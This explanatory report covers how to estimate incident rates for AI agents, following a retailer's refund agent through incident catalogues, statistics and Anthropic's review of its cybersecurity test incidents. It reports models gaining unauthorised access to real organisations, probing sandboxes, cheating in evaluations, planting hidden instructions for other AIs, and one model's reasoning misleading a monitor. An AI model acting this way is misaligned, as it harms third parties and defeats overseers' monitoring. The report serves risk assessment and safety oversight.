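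The retailer plans to stop having staff approve refunds, so one comparison in the registry seems especially relevant to its risk manager. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about agents that needed approval and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, so removing the approver appears to multiply the risk by almost seven. The table splits the same 336 records into events from actual use (attacks and failures without an attacker) and research findings (responsible disclosures and demonstrations).

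| Autonomy | Records | From actual use | With realised harm | Harm among events from actual use | Harm among research findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

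At every level of autonomy, most events from actual use caused harm, while almost no research findings did. The overall share of records involving harm differs between levels because researchers supplied nearly all the records about approval-gated agents but fewer than half of those about fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues also reweighted the full catalogue to give each level the same mix of disclosure types, which changed the shares to 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated agents, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. They don't draw conclusions from these figures either, because so few records describe approval-gated agents in actual use.

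Approval could still have a very large benefit that the registry misses, because nobody writes about it when an approver stops a wrongful refund. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information about how any control performed.

### Counts follow publication

One publisher can supply nearly half of the entries in a smaller list. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It had 44 entries in June 2026. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 2 from companies that shared them anonymously, and 24 from public documents. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are safety reports that accompany new models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post.

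METR's list has seven times as many public cases involving Anthropic's agents as OpenAI's, and none involving Google's or Meta's. All four companies took part in the assessment for which METR compiled the list, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The difference probably reflects how much Anthropic published rather than how often its agents misbehave, since METR included every individual incident it found that a public document described in enough detail. The 18 cases from METR's own evaluations are also a selection. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

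A catalogue of incidents can grow because a company changes its disclosure policy. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unauthorised or unexpected behaviour under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that an event can qualify without causing harm or being part of a wider pattern, and that OpenAI said the six cases did not indicate how often such behaviour occurred. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company is also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. If staff use it, the number of disclosed incidents will probably rise again, even if the models behave no worse.

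Disclosure can also be slow. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that one of the six cases dated from October 2025, and that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened. Counts for recent months are therefore too low, and an apparent improvement in the latest year may only reflect incidents that have not yet been reported.

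General AI incident databases cover far more than agents and depend heavily on news coverage. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505 records) for failures between agents and people. They kept 695 incidents, using a definition of "agent" broad enough to include companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot. They warn that the databases may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. Neither database records how autonomously the system was running or whether a person had to approve its actions. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, so the companies that know most about their own incidents supply little of the data.

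Automated collection creates other problems. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to sort news articles into incidents and hazards. One entry, *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents*, covers a report that 32% of organisations had suffered breaches involving APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The monitor classed this as a single AI hazard. Anyone counting entries would give this industry-wide figure the same weight as one deleted database.

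### Why overlapping lists do not reveal the missing incidents

When two lists are both incomplete, their overlap can sometimes show how much they missed. Ecologists count fish this way, using a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated total is

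N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Wang and colleagues compared records with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, and found only 6 incidents in both. Applying this formula to their figures gives an estimated total of 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53 incidents. The two lists contain 30 different incidents between them, so about 23 would be missing from both.

The formula assumes that every incident is equally likely to enter a list, and that entering one list doesn't affect the chance of entering the other. Neither assumption holds here. An incident that made headlines is likely to enter both databases, while one that stayed inside a company can't enter either. At best, 53 is an estimate of the number of publicised incidents, and it would be the same whether companies had kept a hundred others quiet or a hundred thousand. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their 115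 duplicates, which can't be used to estimate how many events went undisclosed.

Imperfect matching adds an error in the other direction. If one title mentions an agent and the other gives only the product's name, a comparison of titles may count one incident as two, which makes the estimated total too high. When Wang and colleagues searched more broadly, they retrieved 979 records and found only 29 duplicates between the databases. The same formula would give more than 7,000 incidents. The broader search covered many more kinds of case, so the total should be larger, but the share of incidents in both databases also fell from 20% to 3%. Either the databases do contain largely different incidents or the matching missed duplicates, and the formula can't be used to determine which.

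Wang and colleagues could estimate how many relevant records their search had missed because they had the complete databases to sample from. They drew 280 records at random from the 2,775 that the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. That rate implies about 230 missed records in total, so the search caught roughly three quarters of the relevant ones. The same method can't estimate how many incidents never became public, because nobody can draw a random sample of them.

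### Voluntary and mandatory reporting

Even a very good voluntary reporting system doesn't produce an incident rate. Wei and Heim call NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard for voluntary systems run by a non-regulator. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, can guarantee anonymity and offers reporters some protection from liability. Yet, as Kumar and colleagues note, NASA states that its reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend. Airlines log their flight hours, so exposure is known, but people report an unknown share of events, and that share can change.

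A legal duty to report could bring the share of incidents that get reported close to 100% for the events it covers. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The law's text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lists four items for a report, none of which measures exposure: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

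The public can't see the reports either, because they are exempt from public records requests. Even state legislators may receive redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025). The law requires an anonymised, aggregated report every year, starting on 1 January 2027. In May 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page had a portal for submitting reports but no incident figures.

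The threshold for reporting is also very high. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm. The harms range from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. At a hearing in August 2026, a state official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The committee chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A wrongful refund by a retailer's agent would never appear in the annual reports, and if the first report shows no incidents, that will be very weak evidence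 that agents are safe.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents to national regulators. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena still described enforcement of the Act as yet to come, so it had not produced a usable count of incidents by then. Once reports arrive, they will add to that count, but regulators will still need usage data from elsewhere to estimate a rate.

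California may soon expand incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to do so on 18 November 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment eight days earlier, also argues that the state must make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. To turn such reports into a rate, the state would also have to ask developers how much people use their models.

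### What the records are good for

One reliable record is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, so catalogues are a good source for a list of what might go wrong. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The retailer's risk manager can check whether the refund agent will run under a staff member's account and inherit that person's authority. In another case, an agent reportedly exploited a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. Her definition of an incident covers wrongful refunds and disclosures, but not this kind of harm to other customers.

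Incident records can also supply test scenarios and expose gaps in existing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. The registry includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, a kind that InjecAgent does not test. For example, a refund agent could pass all 1,054 cases and still misread an honest customer's request.

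A catalogue gives a minimum for how severe the worst case can be. An agent has already deleted a production database, so anyone who gives an agent permission to delete one should plan for that loss. Catalogues are a poor guide to the average loss, because small losses rarely make the news, and Kumar and colleagues found too little information on financial losses to analyse them. None of METR's 44 cases involved an agent that effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, but this is weak reassurance, because an agent that managed either would be unlikely to end up on the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

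*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends taking denominators from the audit data of organisations that deploy AI. The retailer already has some of this data, covering 60,000 pilot runs and three large refunds that its staff turned down.

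## Using an organisation's own record

An organisation that runs an agent usually has something that surveys and catalogues lack, which is a log of how many times the agent ran. With that log and a count of incidents, the retailer's risk manager can calculate a rate for her own agent instead of borrowing one from other companies. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the event, by writing down what counts as one incident before opening the log.
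2. Count the incidents, and count near misses separately.
3. Count the exposure, meaning the runs in which an incident could have happened.
4. Estimate the detection probability.
5. Work out how much of the record comes from the agent's present configuration.

An organisation can count its incidents only if someone records them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically, as The Decoder reports.

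### Counting the runs

A wrongful refund is hardly possible in a run where the customer only asks about opening hours. If a third of the pilot's 60,000 runs were like that, only the other 40,000 count as exposure to wrongful refunds. The risk manager can still base the estimate on all 60,000 if the same share of customers will ask only about opening hours in production.

Repeated runs of one task are a more serious problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published test results of zero or nearly zero. OpenAI's figure came from many attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and gave its model 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be treated as a count of independent trials. Similarly, 600 scripted conversations that the retailer runs 100 times each are much weaker evidence than 60,000 conversations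 with different customers, because the scripts leave out most of what customers say.

The paper also points out that incidents can occur even when the reported rate is 0%. If a vendor rounds to whole percentages, "0%" in 60,000 runs could mean as many as 299 incidents. A report of zero incidents is even weaker evidence when it omits the number of runs. In August 2026, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The announcement didn't give the number of runs, so readers couldn't use it to calculate how high the rate might be.

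### What a clean record allows

When the number of runs is known, a clean record does set an upper limit on the rate. If each run has probability p of causing an incident and the runs are independent, the chance of no incidents in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), so

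np = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the retailer's 60,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 ÷ 60,000, or one incident in 20,000 runs. At that rate, the 600,000 runs planned for the first year would cause 30 incidents.

Thirty incidents is the upper limit at this level of confidence, not a forecast. The pilot is equally compatible with a rate close to zero. A risk manager who wanted 99% confidence would have to replace the 3 with 4.6 and plan for up to 46 incidents. To show with 95% confidence that the agent would cause less than one incident a year, she would need 1.8 million clean runs, which is three years of production.

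A 95% bound is sometimes wrong, as a simulation in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent* (2026) shows. The true probability of an event could be calculated exactly, and it was 1 in 70. The event never happened in 256 independent trials, an outcome that had a 2.5% chance of occurring. The rule of three would have put the upper bound at 3 ÷ 256, or about 1 in 85, which is below the true rate. Resampling the results, a common way to measure uncertainty, produced an interval of zero width because the data contained no events to resample.

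The rule also fails if the retailer chooses which stretch of the record to present. Suppose the true rate is one in 20,000, and after every incident the team makes a small fix that doesn't change the rate and restarts its count. It will eventually have 60,000 clean runs in a row, and could then truthfully say that its last 60,000 runs were clean. On average, reaching that point will take about 380,000 runs, including the clean ones, and 19 incidents. The retailer can avoid this problem by reporting all the runs.

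A team that wants to keep checking and stop when the evidence is good enough needs a bound that allows for repeated checks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) constructs one for a related quantity, the chance that the next run will fail in a way nobody has seen before. With high probability, the bound stays above the true value throughout the test, so the team can stop whenever the bound falls below a chosen threshold. In its simplest form, the method still requires every input to come independently from the same distribution.

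The retailer's estimate also depends on incidents being independent. If they arrive in batches of ten, a pilot without incidents puts an upper limit only on the number of batches, and thirty batches would be 300 incidents.

The pilot's count of zero means very little for refunds. A wrongful refund could go through only if the approver failed to recognise it, and it would then be missing from the count unless someone checked again later.

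The three wrongful refunds that staff rejected are better evidence than the clean count of what the agent would do without an approver. For a count of three, the 95% interval on the expected number is 0.62 to 8.77, assuming a Poisson distribution. The lower end is the average at which three or more events would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the average at which three or fewer would. Scaled up to 600,000 runs, the estimate is 30 wrongful refunds a year, with an interval of 6 to 88. These near misses make 30 the central estimate, although the clean count had put it at the edge of the plausible range.

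### Incidents that nobody noticed

Both calculations assume that someone noticed everything. If each incident has detection probability d, the expected number of recorded incidents in n runs is d × n × p, and the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

If half of the pilot's incidents went unnoticed, the bound doubles from 30 incidents a year to 60. If nobody looked, d is zero and there is no bound. This may be true of disclosures of customer data, which the approvers had no need to look for.

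The risk manager can still check for disclosures, because the retailer has kept the conversations. Reading a random sample is reliable but slow. If she reads 1,000 of the 60,000 conversations and finds no disclosure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, or 180 in the whole pilot and 1,800 in a year of production. She would have to read all 60,000 and find none to bring the yearly bound down to 30.

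A method that takes less work is to have software flag suspicious conversations and measure how much it misses. Suppose a colleague writes 40 conversations that each contain a wrongful disclosure and hides them in the log, and the software flags 32. The estimated detection probability is then 80%, and the bound for a year is 38 incidents. With only 40 planted cases, the 95% interval for the detection probability runs from 64% to 91%. At 64%, the bound would be 47 incidents.

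In this test, the colleague will tend to plant the kinds of disclosure that people already know to look for. The disclosures that the software misses in real use may be of other kinds, so 80% is probably too high.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published both a count of incidents and a count of runs in 2026. The counts cover tests in which a model has to break into a fictional computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic began searching its old tests for similar cases two days after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

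Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, out of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In one incident, four runs of the same test reached the same organisation. The other two incidents involved one run each, for a total of six runs.

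The search had missed a set of transcripts (logs of what a model did in a run). Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company disclosed it on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

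| Count | Exposure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 47,002 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,501 |
| 4 incidents | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

The highest ratio is about 5,000 times the lowest, although all four describe the same few events. Most of the difference comes from the exposure. The 481 million transcripts include training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and logs of subagents, which are agents that carry out part of a larger task. Many had no internet connection, so this kind of incident could not have happened in them. The 141,006 runs are a better denominator for a rate among hacking tests, but they include every run where access was possible, whether or not the connection was open. If it was open in a tenth of them, the rate among those was one incident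 in 4,700 runs.

The fourth incident does not belong in the top half of the table because it came from transcripts outside the 141,006. Counting it in the numerator would require adding all the missed transcripts to the denominator.

For three incidents, the Poisson interval of 0.62 to 8.77 gives a rate between about 1 in 228,000 and 1 in 16,000. Counting the six runs instead would give a narrower but falsely precise interval, because four of them repeated one test with the same fault. Even three may be too many, because all the incidents happened in environments built by a single partner, where a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open. Counting that shared fault as one event widens the interval to between 1 in 5.6 million and 1 in 25,000.

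The count also depends on how the event is defined. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. In September, after a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and called this misalignment. Someone counting alignment failures from the same transcripts would have recorded none in July and at least three in September. A count based on outcomes, such as access to a system without its owner's permission, would not have changed.

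The count also depends on what the record covers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, in August, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet during the institute's own testing. That incident isn't among the four because it happened in another organisation's tests. In follow-up work, Anthropic also found that models had used faults in its test environments without compromising anything outside them. These near misses aren't in the count either.

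### How the incidents stayed hidden

On 22 July, the day before the review began, Anthropic knew of none of these incidents. Applying the rule of three to the 141,006 runs that day would have given an upper bound of 3 in 141,006. The review then found three incidents and six affected runs, twice as many runs as the bound allowed. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the probability of detecting an incident had been far below 100%.

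Part of the reason, according to Anthropic, is that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The detection probability is the share of runs reviewed multiplied by the share of incidents in those runs that the review detects. If a company reviews a tenth of its runs and detects 80% of the incidents in them, its detection probability is 8%. A clean record is then consistent with an incident rate of up to about 37/n, instead of 3/n.

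Anthropic would not have found these incidents by waiting for the victims to complain. When it published its July report, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity. Two cases are too few to estimate how often victims notice, since even if each had a 78% chance of noticing, there would be a 5% chance that both missed it. But they do show that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that no incidents occurred. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, quote Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, making the same point: "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them."

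Searching records for incidents can be expensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. It adds that legal duties to report begin only when a company knows about an incident, which gives companies little reason to spend money on finding out. But most organisations that use agents have much less to search. The retailer's pilot, for example, is about one eight-thousandth the size of Anthropic's wider scan.

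Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the first three incidents. Its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have flagged two of them. That suggests a detection probability of 67%, but with only three cases the 95% interval runs from 9% to 99%, so the true number of incidents could be from about one to eleven times the recorded number. The three cases are also a biased sample, because somebody eventually found all of them.

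A single detection probability can mislead, as the incident that the monitor would have missed shows. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly and wrongly written in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. The monitor treated this as true and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Of the four incidents, this was the one the monitor was worst at detecting, and Anthropic considers it the most concerning. A company that multiplied all its counts by the same correction factor would underestimate incidents of this kind.

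An independent count would help, because every number in this record comes from the company whose models caused the incidents. Anthropic has signed an agreement for an investigation by METR, which will have access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. On 23 November 2026, METR's list of updates did not include any findings from the investigation.

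METR published a separate report on 5 November on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If similar terms apply to the incident investigation, METR may be able to confirm or dispute the counts without publishing all the figures behind them.

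### Why this is not a rate for ordinary use

Few customers would create any of the test conditions behind the figure of 1 in 47,002, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that a customer's Claude agent will break into someone's computer. The models had instructions to attack a target. They ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, because the purpose was to measure what the models could do. The prompt also stated that they had no internet access, when they did.

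Anthropic believes that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack, and that its safeguards would add protection if it did occur. This is plausible, but Anthropic is an interested party, and the review contains no rate for ordinary use that could confirm its judgement. The ratio of 1 in 120 million can't supply that rate, however large its denominator, because the transcripts that Anthropic lists came mainly from training, tests and internal logs rather than customers' work.

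The incident rate among customers could also be higher than the test rate, because a customer's agent may hold real passwords and read messages from real attackers, and these tests did not measure what happens then. The review provides no rate for wrongful refunds. It is more useful to the retailer as a warning about the first four steps of the procedure, because a well-resourced company searched its own records, found three incidents, and then discovered that it had not examined all of the records.

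### How old the record is

Anthropic had already changed its test conditions by the time the full counts appeared. It had added software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and ends the run, moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed. The four incidents also involved four different models. The 141,006 runs are therefore a limited basis for forecasting even future hacking tests, because most of them combined models and environments that Anthropic no longer uses together.

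The same thing happens to anyone who builds on these models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three successive internal models in July, August to September, and September to October. Those models are unreleased, but the public ones change quickly too. In its September assessment, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as its newer models. By late November, it was publishing results for the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2.

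A replacement model can be much safer in one respect. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that, in a test with deliberately weakened barriers, Mythos 5 misused forbidden resources in 25.8% of scenarios, while the newest models did so in between 0.6% and 1.6%.

A new model can also be worse than the old one in some respects. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Unfinished work is not an incident under the retailer's definition, but the comparison shows that a company can't assume its old record overstates the new model's incident rate just because the new model is more advanced.

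The risk manager therefore has to choose between a long record that mixes several configurations and a short one from the agent she is running now. The rule of three shows how much precision she loses by using the short record. At the planned volume, the retailer's agent makes 50,000 runs a month.

| Clean months under the present configuration | Runs | Upper bound on incidents in the next year |
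|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 36 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 18 |
| 3 | 150,000 | 12 |
| 12 | 600,000 | 3 |
| 36 | 1.8 million | 1 |

In every row, the bound is 36 divided by the number of clean months. The number of runs cancels out, because more runs produce evidence faster but also create more chances for an incident in the coming year. So if a company of any size replaces its model every three months, a clean record under one configuration cannot show that the company should expect fewer than 12 incidents a year. If the company notices only half of its incidents, the bound rises to 24.

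To lower its upper bound on the incident rate, the company has to include older runs and assume that the new configuration is no worse than the old one. The runs themselves can't justify this assumption. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for agents that work through tasks in several steps. It warns that the bounds hold only under assumptions about how results carry over, that audits don't test these assumptions, and that changing them can change a bound substantially.

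Records that contain incidents have the same problem. Suppose that after ten months of production the retailer has had 8 incidents in 500,000 runs. It then switches to a new model and has none in the next 100,000. This is only weak evidence that the new model is safer, because at the old rate the retailer would have expected 1.6 incidents in those runs and had a 20% chance of seeing none. For that chance to fall to 5%, it would need 187,500 runs without an incident. Those runs would take almost four months, and by then the retailer may have switched models again.

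A company can reduce the loss by recording the date of every configuration change, so that it can split the log afterwards. Some old runs remain informative about the parts that did not change. If the retailer replaces the model but keeps its refund software, the pilot is still good evidence about whether the software pays the wrong amount when it receives a correct request, but much weaker evidence about whether the new model will send the software a wrong request.

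How much the pilot reveals about production also depends on the kind of incident. Removing the approver makes the pilot's count of wrongful payments almost useless, but the approver did little to prevent disclosures of customer data. If the risk manager searches the pilot's conversations thoroughly and finds no disclosures, she has some reason to add those 60,000 runs to the production record. After two months in production without a disclosure, adding them would lower her upper bound from 18 disclosures a year to 11. Statistical methods can give old runs partial weight, but someone still has to judge how closely the old configuration resembles the new one.

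## How differences between deployments change the rate

A company that changes its own agent has to judge how far the agent's past incident record still applies. This judgment is harder when a company borrows a rate from someone else's agent, which may have a different model, instructions, tools, permissions and infrastructure, as well as different users and attackers. Each of these differences can change how often incidents happen, how large they are, or both. Developers and testers have measured some of them, mostly in tests rather than in ordinary use.

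### The model and its instructions

The model affects how often an agent tries something harmful. After its four incidents, Anthropic compared eight Claude models in the same simulated scenarios. In one, the agent had a software or data task that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. In another, a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent had to find a hidden piece of information that lay outside the systems it was supposed to search. In the capture-the-flag exercise, Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system.

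| Model | Runs that tried to cross the sandbox boundary | Capture-the-flag runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

These results suggest that the retailer can't adjust a borrowed rate by applying a single risk multiplier for each model. The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, so a model's position in one scenario did not help predict its position in the other. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a low rate in one scenario doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs.

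The percentages are too high to use as rates for ordinary work, because an automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In every run where the model took a severely harmful action, it had also expressed a correct belief that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic is unsure how precisely the results rank its models.

The same model can also behave very differently across situations. Anthropic cut off the transcripts of three real incidents just before a harmful step and let other models take the next turn. Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time in the Mythos 5 incident, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 incident, and almost never in the incident involving an internal research model.

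Further training can change a model's behaviour even if its name stays the same. In a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, the released version of Opus 4.8 never attacked. A variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating attacked in 38% of runs. Few companies would train a model that way on purpose, but a company that retrains a model on its own data can't assume the published results still hold.

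Instructions change the rate partly by changing what the agent treats as allowed. After Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5 was harder to influence. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. A line in the retailer's instructions that forbids refunds without a matching order might therefore work well with one model and badly with its successor.

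### Tools and permissions

An agent's tools and permissions limit how much damage its mistakes can do. If the retailer's refund tool had rejected every payment above £1,000, it would have blocked all three large wrongful refunds that staff caught in the pilot. The agent might still make just as many mistakes, but no single wrongful refund could cross the incident threshold.

Companies differ widely in how they set permissions. SecureWorld reports that in EMA's survey, 34.2% of organisations check an agent's authorisation when it tries to act, while the rest rely on periodic reviews or permissions they set once and leave in place. Only 54.5% enforce a separate identity for each agent.

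Shared credentials, like the engineer's access that Amazon's Kiro inherited, could plausibly make incidents more frequent and larger. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* reports a June 2026 survey of 107 companies with more than 100 employees. Of the 74 companies where at least some agents shared credentials, 47 (63.5%) had an incident or near miss in the previous year, compared with 9 (40.9%) of the 22 where every agent had its own restricted identity.

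The 95% interval is 52–74% for the companies with shared credentials and 21–64% for the others. The interval for the 23-point gap between them is about −1 to 46 points, so the survey is compatible with either no difference or a very large one.

Even a precisely measured gap wouldn't show that sharing credentials causes incidents. The rate of incidents and near misses was 49% among companies with up to 1,000 employees and 63% among larger ones. Larger companies probably run more agents, which gives them more chances both to share a credential and to have an incident. VentureBeat found that the gap was concentrated among the smaller companies, so company size probably doesn't fully explain it, but those companies could still differ in how many agents they run. Companies may also discover their shared credentials because they are investigating an incident.

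It is unclear which respondents belong in each group. About 34 said that every agent had its own identity, but only 22 were counted in that group, because respondents could choose several answers and about a dozen had evidently also reported sharing. Companies that can tell their agents apart may also notice more near misses, which would make separate identities look less useful than they are. Across the whole sample, 36% of respondents reported a near miss and 18% a confirmed incident.

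An insurer could reasonably ask about shared credentials, since the mechanism is believable and asking takes little effort. But a one-third discount would be hard to justify from these numbers.

### Infrastructure, users and attackers

Two companies can use the same model on different servers and get different faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a 2025 fault that sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI over about three weeks. Another fault, on the servers behind Anthropic's own interface, caused errors as the model generated text.

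At production volume, the retailer's agent would make about 35,000 runs in three weeks. If each run needs seven requests, fewer than one request would have gone to the wrong server on average. But follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server as the first, so even with a low average, one customer could have had a whole conversation affected while everyone else had no problems.

Infrastructure also includes the safeguards around a model. Anthropic tested whether its product safeguards would have stopped its first three incidents. The software that blocks hacking requests to Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three. The software that checks each action in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked two and mostly failed in the third. Anthropic had run the original hacking exercises without either safeguard because both flag too much legitimate work in such exercises.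 The same models could therefore have had a far lower rate of these incidents in a product, although software that looks for hacking would not prevent a wrongful refund.

Users and attackers determine what an agent is asked to do and what it reads. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried, during the institute's hacking tests in July 2026, to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. A company whose agent reads public code is exposed to that kind of attack. The retailer's agent mostly reads messages from customers, so its main threat is fraud. Fraudsters will have more reason to try once they learn that nobody checks refunds any more, and a pilot in which staff approved every refund can't show how many will try.

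The rate also depends on how weak the target is. The testing company Irregular built the exercises behind Anthropic's incidents. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that one real website that models broke into lacked several common protections, so most frontier models would have found it easy to exploit. Irregular concludes that the incident is weak evidence about any particular model. That is reasonable as a claim about skill, but the AISI tests suggest that models also differ in how willing they are to attack.

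These differences can compound. If two deployments differ threefold in each of six respects, and the effects multiply, their incident rates differ by a factor of 3⁶, or 729. The effects won't multiply exactly, since the same instruction can restrain one model and not another, but gaps of that size shouldn't be surprising.

### Two test results 1,900 times apart

AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In its first review of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six affected runs (0.004%). AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, although both figures seem to measure how often an agent under test does something unauthorised to the outside world.

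The test conditions are a much better explanation for the gap than chance. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for AISI's rate would be 4–15%, and even 4% is more than 900 times Anthropic's rate.

| Condition | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Unsanctioned actions directed at real people, organisations or services, successful or not | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems |
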